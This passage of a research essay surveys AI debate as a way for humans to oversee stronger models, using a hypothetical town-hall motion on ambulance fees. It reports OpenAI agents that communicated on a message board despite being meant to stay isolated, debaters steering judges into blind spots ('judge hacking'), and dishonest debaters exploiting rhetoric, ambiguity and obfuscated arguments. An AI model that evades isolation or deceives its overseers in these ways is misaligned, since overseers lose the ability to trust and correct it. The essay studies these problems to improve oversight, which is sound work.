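Both teams excluded motions with no objective answer, which make up most public debates. Rahman and colleagues used only claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive topics, on which people hold the strongest views, because these often have no objective answer. They plan to cover these topics in a separate paper, with different measures.

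The accuracy figures do not carry over by analogy. If 20 people at the town hall switch from supporting the ambulance fee to opposing it, neither study gives a way to tell whether they have moved to a better view or a worse one. The finding that an opponent protects right answers has no clear counterpart either, because an opponent might equally protect a prejudice.

An earlier paper by members of the same team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), tested debate on subjective questions and measured persuasion instead of accuracy. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's persona, not the one they had favoured beforehand. At a town hall, two debaters with that tendency might both side with the majority, so the organiser has good reason to assign the sides. Speaking second in each round was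 also a significant advantage, so the debaters should at least take turns going first.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares how people's opinions change after talking to an LLM with how they change in deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issue and answers the survey again. If the changes are similar, the LLM has at least moved people in the direction that careful discussion tends to move them. This method doesn't require a correct answer, but it assumes that deliberative polls are a good model of how opinions should form. The study tested conversations with one model at a time, not debates.

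For the ambulance motion, an organiser could already borrow part of the experimental method by polling the audience separately on the factual claims. The organiser could ask, before and after the debate, whether fees reduced needless calls in other cities, which researchers can investigate. Someone could learn the right answer and still vote either way on the fee.

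## Rhetoric and persuasion: what human judges reward

When two copies of one model debate under the same instructions, as in the experiments on prior beliefs, neither side has much of an advantage in style, but speakers at a public debate are rarely so evenly matched. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how much style can affect a verdict. They had LLMs argue over detective stories, rewrote one side's speeches to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, and asked 369 people which suspect was guilty.

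### Similar evidence in a different style

In one of the four stories, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bed during a cocktail party. The thief is Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. One debater accused her, and the other accused an innocent colonel with large pockets who had also gone to the restroom near the bedroom. In each story, the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had suspected most after the culprit.

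Each debater set out facts, made an accusation, and then gave a rebuttal. The judges hadn't read the story. Each judge read one debate and could earn an extra 50 cents for the right answer.

The researchers produced a plain version of each debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered version, they replaced one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other speeches unchanged.

| Technique | What the altered speeches do | Shift towards the altered side (95% interval) |
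|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keep returning to one early fact as the standard for judging all the others | 9.2 points (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Reason badly, for instance by inferring a person's character from one outburst | 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in technical terms, so that a wrong time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency" | 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8) |
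| Length | Add a second reason with its own evidence | 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| All four combined | | 8.6 points (2.9 to 14.2) |

The truthful side used each technique in as many debates as the other side did, so a general shift towards the altered speeches can't come from those speeches being right. If A is the first speaker and B the second, the shift is

½ × [P(judge picks A when A's speeches are altered) − P(judge picks A when B's speeches are altered)].

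Judges picked the first speaker 67% of the time when its own speeches were altered and 50% of the time when its opponent's were. Half of that difference is 8.5 points, close to the 8.6 in the table. In a hall of 200, a shift of this size would turn a tie into a win by about 117 votes to 83.

The combined result is fairly solid, since chance alone would produce it about twice in a thousand experiments. No single technique had a significant effect, because only about 80 people judged each one, so the figures don't show that length works better than jargon. The length result may not reflect a bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason and extra evidence, and judges can reasonably give weight to a second relevant reason.

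Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by showing each altered version to six LLMs and keeping it only if at least one changed its verdict in favour of the altered side and none moved the other way. Unscreened jargon would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win goes through a similar selection, and so did the LLM debaters of 2024, because another model ranked their arguments by how convincing they were.

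A bigger limitation is that only one side in each debate used a technique, whereas both sides at a public event would have the same techniques available. The effects might cancel out, although the audience would then have to follow two cases full of jargon. They might also not cancel out, because a fallacy is more useful to a debater who has no good argument.

Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the other side can respond. But the other side's speeches were the same in every version, so they rebutted the plain accusation rather than the altered one. The other side had no chance to point out a fallacy or restate the jargon in ordinary words, which is a large part of an opponent's role. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unchallenged rhetoric.

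Judges favored the first speaker whether or not it was right, picking it 63% of the time when it accused the culprit and 59% when it accused the innocent suspect. As a result, they were right only a little more than half the time overall. Liu and colleagues attribute the first speaker's advantage to speaking order. However, each story kept the same order in all its versions, and there were only four stories, so the first speaker may have had the more suspicious-looking suspect to accuse.

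After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Among those who had read an altered version, 88 people (30%) correctly identified the altered side. They had picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting a technique may protect people from it, or people who have just rejected a speaker's case may be quicker to call that speaker biased.

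### Judge hacking

Liu and colleagues told the LLMs which techniques to use. A debater in training would have to discover them, and the rewards encourage it to do so. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, warns in the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

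A judge who is rarely wrong about individual claims can still get many debates wrong. Suppose a judge at the town hall is wrong about only 5 claims in 100, but those 5 are always about alarming percentages. The judge hears that dangerous delays doubled in a town that introduced an ambulance fee, and doesn't ask whether they rose from one to two. Under the 2018 rules, one disputed point can settle the whole question, so a debater who steers every debate to such figures could make the judge wrong in far more than 5% of debates.

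Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy but warns that they can amplify errors the jurors share. In an evenly balanced case, for instance, the 8.6-point shift from the detective stories would lead a majority of 101 independent jurors to favor the altered speech about 96% of the time. Carro and colleagues cite a later paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for juries on theoretical grounds and call urgently for solutions to judge hacking. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, voting added little to the protection people got from the debate itself.

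How often judge hacking would happen with human judges is unknown. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used AI judges, treats it as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and they think researchers have studied the human side of AI training far too little.

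### How persuasive LLMs are

LLMs can compete with good human debaters without special tricks. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate, with the speakers' identities removed. The LLM won 51.2% of the time, presumably 256 of 500 individual verdicts, and had the sixth-best average score among the 21 debaters.

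The LLM generally received higher marks than the humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about equal marks on most points of substance, such as evidence and originality. Its better presentation didn't bring many extra wins. Raters' views tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the LLM or the human, so an audience's judgement of who debated better may not be independent of who persuaded them.

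Newer models did better in a different test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person.

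The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraising canvasser.

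These were separate one-to-one conversations without an opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. The debaters were also outside their usual setting, typing to a stranger instead of speaking to a live audience. The results show that current LLMs can be very persuasive when no opponent rebuts them, but not how they would do against a champion debater on stage.

Much of the AI systems' advantage came from the length or speed of their replies. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also gave 43 debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the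 restricted AI only tied. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered.

The researchers think the AI wins by making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

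The explanation fits the difference between the two versions of the AI better than it fits the restricted AI's tie with the debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims.

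A more worrying finding for public debate is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is a further reason not to treat the polls after Project Debater's contests as evidence of learning.

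### Better arguments or just more of them

These results can be read as good news for debates between LLMs. If both sides are highly persuasive, each will find the strongest version of its case and state it clearly. Each will also face an opponent that can recognise a false claim within seconds, a check that listeners in the one-to-one conversations lacked. In the hidden-text experiments of 2024, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and longer arguments did no harm.

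The pessimistic reading starts from the observation that a false claim takes one sentence to make but may take five to refute. Suppose each side at the town hall makes 15 claims about ambulance fees, 5 of them doubtful. An opponent with the same number of words might properly answer two or three of the doubtful claims and still have time for its own case. The audience would probably not notice the others. Since claims seem to persuade whether or not they are accurate, both debaters would have reason to keep adding them, and people could leave more confident but worse informed.

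The first reading seems right when false claims hurt the debater who makes them, as they did in 2024, when software checked every quotation. The 2018 rule that a debater need refute only one of its opponent's claims would also help, but only if the audience followed it, because each extra claim a debater made would then give its opponent another way to win. Without agreed documents or such a rule, the second reading is more plausible for the ambulance fee.

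### What a vote shift measures

A vote shift doesn't show why people changed their minds. The altered speeches in the detective debates gained 8.6 points, not far below the 10.3 points that winners gain on average at Open to Debate. The comparison is rough, because judges who have never heard of either suspect are easier to sway than people with a view on globalization. Still, jargon or a longer list of reasons could account for much of a typical shift.

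A town hall also has no control group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared participants whom an AI had tried to persuade with people who had chatted about something else, so they could exclude changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. An organiser could do something similar by polling residents who didn't attend at the same two times as the audience, ideally after choosing at random whom to invite.

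Most of the effect may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the imagined town hall's gain of 24 votes faded at the same rate as the AI systems' effect, three or four would remain. A vote at the exit can reasonably decide a contest, but a council that wants to know what residents think should ask them again later.

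The detective study's method would also be useful for motions about values, because measuring the effect of style doesn't require a correct answer. Before the event, an organiser could show one test group the planned speeches and another group the same speeches with one side's rewritten in plainer language. If the votes differed substantially, style would be influencing them. The test wouldn't show which group had voted better, but it would give the organiser a reason to edit the speeches.

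### Safeguards

Limiting both debaters to equal length has the best evidence, though it is indirect. In one experiment, limiting length and speed removed the AI systems' lead over expert humans in conversation, but the experiment didn't measure whether listeners ended up closer to the truth. An equal limit prevents one side from winning by volume, but it doesn't make either side more accurate, since two LLMs could both fill the space with claims.

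LLMs are bad at keeping to a length. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models regularly wrote too much and others too little, so they adjusted the target each day:

next target = (desired average − p × average so far) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of the planned messages already collected. If the desired average is 51 words and the first 40% of messages averaged 60, the next target is 45. This evens out thousands of messages, but it can't keep a single live speech to time.

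To keep speaking order from favouring one side, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time, without seeing the other's. They also made a second copy of every debate with the order reversed. They didn't test how much difference these measures made. A live event can easily copy the first measure and replace the second with a coin toss.

No one has tested whether fact checks help audiences in these settings. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract each persuader's claims and check them by searching the web, but they did this only to measure accuracy and never showed listeners the results. Even a perfect fact checker would miss much of what moved the judges in the detective debates, because the LLMs there were told not to invent anything and a fallacy can be built entirely from true statements.

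Liu and colleagues suggest that judges should assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, much as checklists have helped courtroom judges, but they haven't tested this. In their study, 242 judges explained their verdicts, and those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The gap may be due less to good judging than to the use of detective stories, in which physical evidence such as a dent in the carpet tends to identify the thief. At the town hall, asking people to give a reason with their vote would at least help the organiser correct errors. If 20 of the people who switched cited the same figure and it turned out to be wrong, the organiser could tell everyone who attended.

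Another idea is to have a third AI system warn the judges. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this system flag claims likely to exploit human biases, and that judges rate how true each claim is before they choose a winner. The warnings could help, since judges who recognised the altered side in the detective debates were less likely to have picked it. But a system that flags one side more often will influence the vote, and the audience can't easily tell whether the flags are fair. Liu and colleagues have released their 68 debates, which would make a good first test because the researchers know which speeches they altered.

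## Machine speed and what an audience can follow

The gap between machines and people is far smaller in words than the 17 million to one measured in raw data. A leading LLM writes about ten times faster than people read, but it can be slower than its audience if it reasons at length before each turn.

### Reading time and writing time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a debate of six turns with 100 words each, the limit that Carro and colleagues set for human judges, takes just over two and a half minutes to read. Listening takes longer. Brysbaert puts reading aloud at 183 words a minute, and Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*, a textbook chapter on public speaking, puts ordinary adult speech at 120 to 150.

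LLMs write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 600-word debate is roughly 800 tokens. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 54 tokens a second, or about 40 words. The firm's other readings for the model range from 45 to 71 tokens a second. At 54, the model could write the whole debate in about 15 seconds.

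Claude Opus 5 normally runs at about the same speed, but it has a fast mode roughly 2.5 times as quick, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In that mode it could write all six turns in about six seconds, the time a person takes to read the first 24 words. The complaint that machines would finish before people had understood the first sentence is therefore nearly true in the literal sense.

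Debates between AI systems can also be slow, because many LLMs now write out long private reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that GPT-6 Astra takes 214 seconds to begin its answer at its highest setting. Each debater has to wait for the other's speech before replying, so over six alternating turns the waits add up to more than 21 minutes. At the lowest setting, each wait is about 2.5 seconds.

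| What happens to the 600 words | Time |
|---|---|
| A person reads them silently (238 words a minute) | 2 min 31 s |
| A person reads them aloud (183 words a minute) | 3 min 17 s |
| A speaker delivers them at 150 words a minute | 4 min |
| GPT-6 Astra writes them, without thinking time | 15 s |
| GPT-6 Astra thinks and writes, lowest setting | about 30 s |
| GPT-6 Astra thinks and writes, highest setting | about 22 min |

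The waits were measured on the firm's own test questions, so a debate turn might take more or less time. Still, two models running at full effort would probably keep the audience waiting. If both debaters write each turn at the same time, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the total wait falls by half.

### Choosing the pace

Software can hold back a model's speech and play it to the audience at whatever speed the organiser chooses. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a test in which participants listened to full 20-minute debates between two AI systems and voted before and after. At 150 words a minute, such a debate contains about 3,000 words, which GPT-6 Astra could write in 75 seconds.

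A synthetic voice could safely speak somewhat faster than a person. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that several studies found listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute. But that is too fast for some people in an audience. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, and Brysbaert found lower rates among older adults and people reading in a second language. A voice at 150 words a minute with an on-screen transcript would suit nearly everyone and let people go back to sentences they missed.

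### Fast talking in American school debate

Some debaters in American schools and colleges have long spoken too fast for outsiders to follow. In policy debate, two teams of two argue over a proposal for government action. According to the sound studies blog Sounding Out!, successful debaters sometimes speak at up to 400 words a minute. They call the technique "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading". *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast?* (2020), a post on the debate blog The 3NR, reprints a passage from Ben Lerner's novel *The Topeka School* in which a boy reads out evidence at 340 words a minute while the judges take notes in shorthand and barely look at him. The narrator compares the scene to a ritual of speaking in tongues.

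Nobody seems to know how the practice began, but The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) traces complaints about it to a 1918 article by Chas F. Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota.

A six-minute speech holds 900 words at 150 words a minute and 2,400 at 400, so a debater who speaks fast can present far more evidence. Judges also penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered. An undated student essay, *A Stand Against Spreading in Debate*, describes the aim of speaking fast as reading out more points than the other team can cover, forcing them to concede one. If one team does this and the judges can follow, the other team has to speed up too.

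Teams also share their documents so that everyone can read along. A former debater interviewed for the USC Digital Folklore Archives says that people can read the evidence much faster than they can hear it. This is true of ordinary speech, but the fastest debaters speak 2,400 words in six minutes, and an average reader would need ten minutes to read that many. A lay audience therefore can't keep up with them, even with a transcript.

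By 2002, policy debate was in sharp decline at the National Forensic League, a school debating association renamed the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) in 2014. About 600 of its 1,700 schools still took part. In *NFL's New Debate Division*, the coach Donus Roberts (2002) complained that the existing formats were "filled with code-words that ordinary people do not understand" and that debaters often spoke too fast. He announced a trial year for a new event, provisionally named Controversy, which later became Public Forum. The league created it partly because of speed, but also because it wanted more members, more income and something that television might broadcast.

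The new rules mainly reduced the incentive to squeeze in more arguments, since there is little point in adding one if the judge can't follow the speech. Roberts wanted librarians, business people and other "ordinary citizens who vote and sit on juries" as judges, and he ruled out college debaters and former debaters. The topic changed every month, which left teams less time to collect evidence. A round took 33 minutes. In the final speech, each team could argue only one issue, and a speaker who argued more lost the debate. A team could also win every issue and still lose because it had communicated badly.

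Other organisers have tried to punish speed directly. College rules for another format, published by the University of Lynchburg, encourage judges to warn anyone who speaks too fast. If the speaker ignores the warning, the judge should normally rule against them, even if they won on the arguments.

Not everyone in the league welcomed Roberts's plan. Peters (2003) replied with dismay that one of the league's most decorated coaches had dismissed all its other events. The NSDA still recruits community members as Public Forum judges, but the rules haven't entirely prevented fast speaking. The student who wrote against spreading encountered it at a Public Forum tournament, where opponents spoke too fast to understand. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

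LLM debaters would have the same incentive if judges penalized them for leaving points unanswered, and they can produce extra points with very little computation. The 2018 rule that refuting one claim is enough would remove much of this incentive.

### A machine for the fast format

In November 2025, Roush, Gonier and colleagues presented DeepDebater, a system that automates policy debate, in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. They criticise Project Debater's format as extremely short and designed for spectacle, and argue that debates simplified for lay audiences leave out the strategy of real competition.

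DeepDebater produces all eight speeches and the cross-examinations of a debate round. It uses a database of more than three million "cards", quotations that school and college debaters have used in tournaments, each with a source and a one-line summary. Teams of LLM programs build each argument in stages. One searches for cards, another drafts the argument, and a third criticises the draft until it passes or the allotted rounds of review run out. To argue that a plan would cause harm, for instance, the system needs evidence that the harm isn't already happening, that the plan would trigger it, and that it would be serious.

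Nobody without debate training judged DeepDebater. Roush and colleagues had an AI judge, Google's Gemini, read transcripts of 20 whole rounds, in each of which people had written the opposing side's opening speech. Gemini gave DeepDebater the win in 17. When Claude and GPT-4.1 judged the same rounds, DeepDebater's win rate was 80% and 83%, although 83% doesn't correspond to a whole number of wins out of 20. Five experienced coaches rated separate arguments, not complete debates. On a five-point scale for quality, they gave the system's arguments 4.32 and those written by people 3.65.

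These results suggest that the system builds good policy arguments by the standards of specialists and other LLMs, but they aren't evidence that an audience could follow a round. Roush and colleagues designed a version for spectators, in which animated faces speak the text and a screen shows the full transcript. Spectators can choose the topic, and volunteers can replace one of the teams. But Claude or Gemini decides who won, so debaters don't have to persuade the kind of listener who made Public Forum debaters slow down.

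### More text than anyone can read

A comfortable speaking rate doesn't help if there is too much to say. The most extreme example so far is a July 2026 incident, not a debate, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. At Brysbaert's average rate, a person needs about 52 hours to read one million tokens. If the transcripts had averaged only that length, one reader would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

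METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. They considered the job "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but single messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they had to trust the analysis to a substantial extent.

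They also found that the reading model would often uncritically adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. That would be a serious fault in a model summarising a debate. Suppose the organiser of the ambulance debate lets two LLMs argue at full length overnight and has a third pick the highlights for the audience. If the third model tends to accept whatever case it is reading, its summary could make both cases look stronger than they are and leave out the weaknesses each side exposed in the other.

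It would be safer to give the debaters themselves the word limit and let them choose what to say. Each has a reason to use its 300 words on its strongest points and on the opponent's worst mistake. But both debaters have an interest in the outcome, and the audience won't hear about a problem that neither mentions, as with the rainy season in Bali.

### Reasoning behind the speeches

A short speech can also have a lot of unseen text behind it. If GPT-6 Astra writes its private reasoning as fast as its answers, it could write about 8,700 words in the 214-second wait. An audience would need 36 minutes to read the reasoning behind each 40-second speech. This is a rough upper estimate, because part of the wait may be delay in the service.

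The audience may not need to see a debater's private text. People also think before they speak, and nobody asks the paramedic to publish her notes before she argues against the fee. The accuracy of the claims in the speech matters most. But the private text could reveal that a debater had identified a figure as doubtful and used it anyway, and voters would want to know that.

DeepDebater's demonstration provides some openness by streaming the programs' searches and discussions on a screen as they draft. No spectator could read all of that, since a single argument often involves hundreds of pieces of evidence, but a journalist could search a saved copy afterwards. Developers of commercial models may not allow even this. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let the METR investigators publish only thirty direct excerpts from its agents' reasoning.

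Two systems might also communicate in a form that people can't readily understand. The agents on the message board often wrote in heavily abbreviated capitals, with underscores joining the words, but they were writing for one another, whereas debaters write for people who vote. In a simple debate, an organiser can also ensure that the two systems exchange only the text shown on screen. This is harder to guarantee once the debaters can search the web or run programs, since OpenAI's agents communicated even though they weren't supposed to have a way to do so.

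### What a human pace costs

With a clock and a transcript, the objection that machines talk too fast is weak, but the objection that they produce too much still holds. In 20 minutes, GPT-6 Astra could write about 49,000 words, but an audience listening at 150 words a minute would hear only 3,000, so somebody has to leave out the other 94%.

Length made little difference to accuracy in the hidden-text experiments, so such cuts would have done little harm there. But those judges were answering questions about a short story, and public policy often depends on more evidence than that.

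School debate gives a better idea of what is lost when debaters speak slowly enough for an audience to follow. At an ordinary pace, a four-minute Public Forum speech is about 600 words, which is enough to name a problem and propose a remedy, but probably not to prove every step between them with quoted evidence, as policy debaters try to do. Roush and colleagues have a point when they complain about simplified formats, because Public Forum covers less material, although its judges can follow the whole debate.

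For the ambulance fee, the missing material might be a breakdown of calls by district, which could matter more than anything in the speeches. The council could publish a written case from each side a week before the debate and keep the evening for the points on which they disagree. At 2,400 words each, the two cases would take an average reader about 20 minutes, but many people would vote without having read them. The extra time also wouldn't help with some arguments, because people can't check them even by reading carefully.

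## Arguments too long for anyone to check

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics. The debaters stood in for AI systems that understand a subject better than their judge does. One puzzle was about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? (It stays the same.)

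*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The team set the target this high because it wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage rather than a small statistical one. The early debates missed the target. Crowd workers rushed through the transcripts, and even capable judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate didn't reach reliable verdicts.

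### How dishonest debaters escaped

The early debates had few rules, and dishonest debaters could easily avoid answering questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

The team therefore required each debater to support an answer with two to four short claims. Both sides raised objections, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. These rules made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could now exploit the ambiguity of claims limited to 250 characters.

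One debater claimed that the iceberg floats deeper once its air has escaped, so it pushes aside more water and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does push aside more water, but the tub needn't overflow, because the ice may only be taking up space that the air filled before. If it means the ice and the air together, pushing aside more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't push aside more. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the half of the argument under attack.

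The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. With AI debaters, the organisers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the claim that water spills, and if it answers that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers at different times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

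Human debaters cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for cross-examining a copy. In one, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters return to an earlier point and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who has read only the early part of the debate answers the question. The team thought cross-examination helped in practice but gave no accuracy figures.

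Here a debate between LLMs could improve on one between people. Suppose one LLM tells the town hall that the ambulance fee won't affect people in need. Its opponent could ask a saved copy of that LLM whether "people in need" includes families just above the poverty line, and put the answer on the screen. The audience would only have to read one question and one answer. But an LLM's answers to the same question vary by chance, and the 2019 rules let a debater ask about ten times and choose which answer to show, so the screen should also show how often the copy gave that answer.

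### An error that neither side can find

Cross-examination didn't help when a debater couldn't find the mistake in a wrong argument. Elizabeth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate over a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes when she found an argument for the wrong answer that used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake.

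In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but even the dishonest one doesn't know where the error is.

Suppose a debater claims that the ambulance fee will delay no serious call, and supports this with a forecast of 100 steps, all of which must hold. One step is wrong, but checking a step takes an hour with the call records, and the judge has time to check only one. The opponent has seen similar forecasts fail in other cities and is sure that this forecast is wrong too, but doesn't know which step is wrong.

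If the opponent knew which step was wrong, it would name it and win. Because it doesn't know, it has to pick a step at random, and it loses 99 times out of 100. Repeatedly splitting the forecast in half doesn't help, because it takes about seven splits to get down to one step and the opponent has to guess the faulty half each time. It guesses correctly all seven times in only one of 128 attempts.

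The judge also learns very little from finding that a step is sound. Suppose the judge begins by thinking it equally likely that the forecast is faultless and that it contains one error. After k steps have passed,

chance that the forecast contains an error = (100 − k) / (200 − k).

| Steps checked, all sound | Chance that the forecast contains an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 50 | 33.3% |
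| 90 | 9.1% |

The judge would do no better by siding with whoever insists that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound forecast.

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for building such arguments. To defend a false conclusion, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies the conclusion. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it can't imply the false conclusion, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The debater then splits each claim in the same way with a new statement. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false, and the debater doesn't know which.

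As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two of them contained around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from a small group working on a few puzzles. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

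The problem also undid a theoretical gain. If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check. In practice, an argument has to be short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many errors. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong for the forecast to fail, ten random checks would expose a bad step about nine times in ten.

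### Writing out every step

One reply is to require debaters to explain every step of their arguments. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the first debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second looks for a faulty step, and the person judges only the step it points to. An honest debater can always win with realistic computing power, because each step is simple enough for that debater to check.

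The debaters have to do the extra work of making their arguments checkable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes software, which would have to document every piece of code so completely that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), even a short piece of machine reasoning can become too long to produce once every step is in a form that people can judge. For example, if the length of the readable version grows with the cube of the original's, 1,000 steps become a billion.

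For many public questions this may still be practical. Tracing each of the ambulance forecast's 100 steps back to individual entries in the call records might take 100,000 lines, but an LLM could read all of them and show the audience the one line it disputes. The method can't handle knowledge that nobody can write out this way, such as a paramedic's sense, after twenty years, of who will hesitate to call.

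### Making the debater defend its doubts in numbers

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, still examines only part of an argument but changes who has to find the error. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
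2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims.
4. The prover earns points if the new figures show an error in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they show the opposite.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that claim.
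6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new figures.

Each round counts more than the one before, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when it exposes a bad estimate.

In the forecast with one hidden error, the estimator can declare the conclusion false and give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. These figures are consistent with exactly one step being wrong. To win, the dishonest prover has to find a figure that is badly off. It can't locate the error, so it will probably pick a sound step, where the estimator was off by only one percentage point, and gain almost nothing.

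However, the estimator can give the same figures when all 100 steps are sound. The honest prover can't find an error larger than one point either, so it loses too. The protocol rejects both forecasts because it can't distinguish between them.

To win, an honest prover needs an argument that is stable. In plain words, small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

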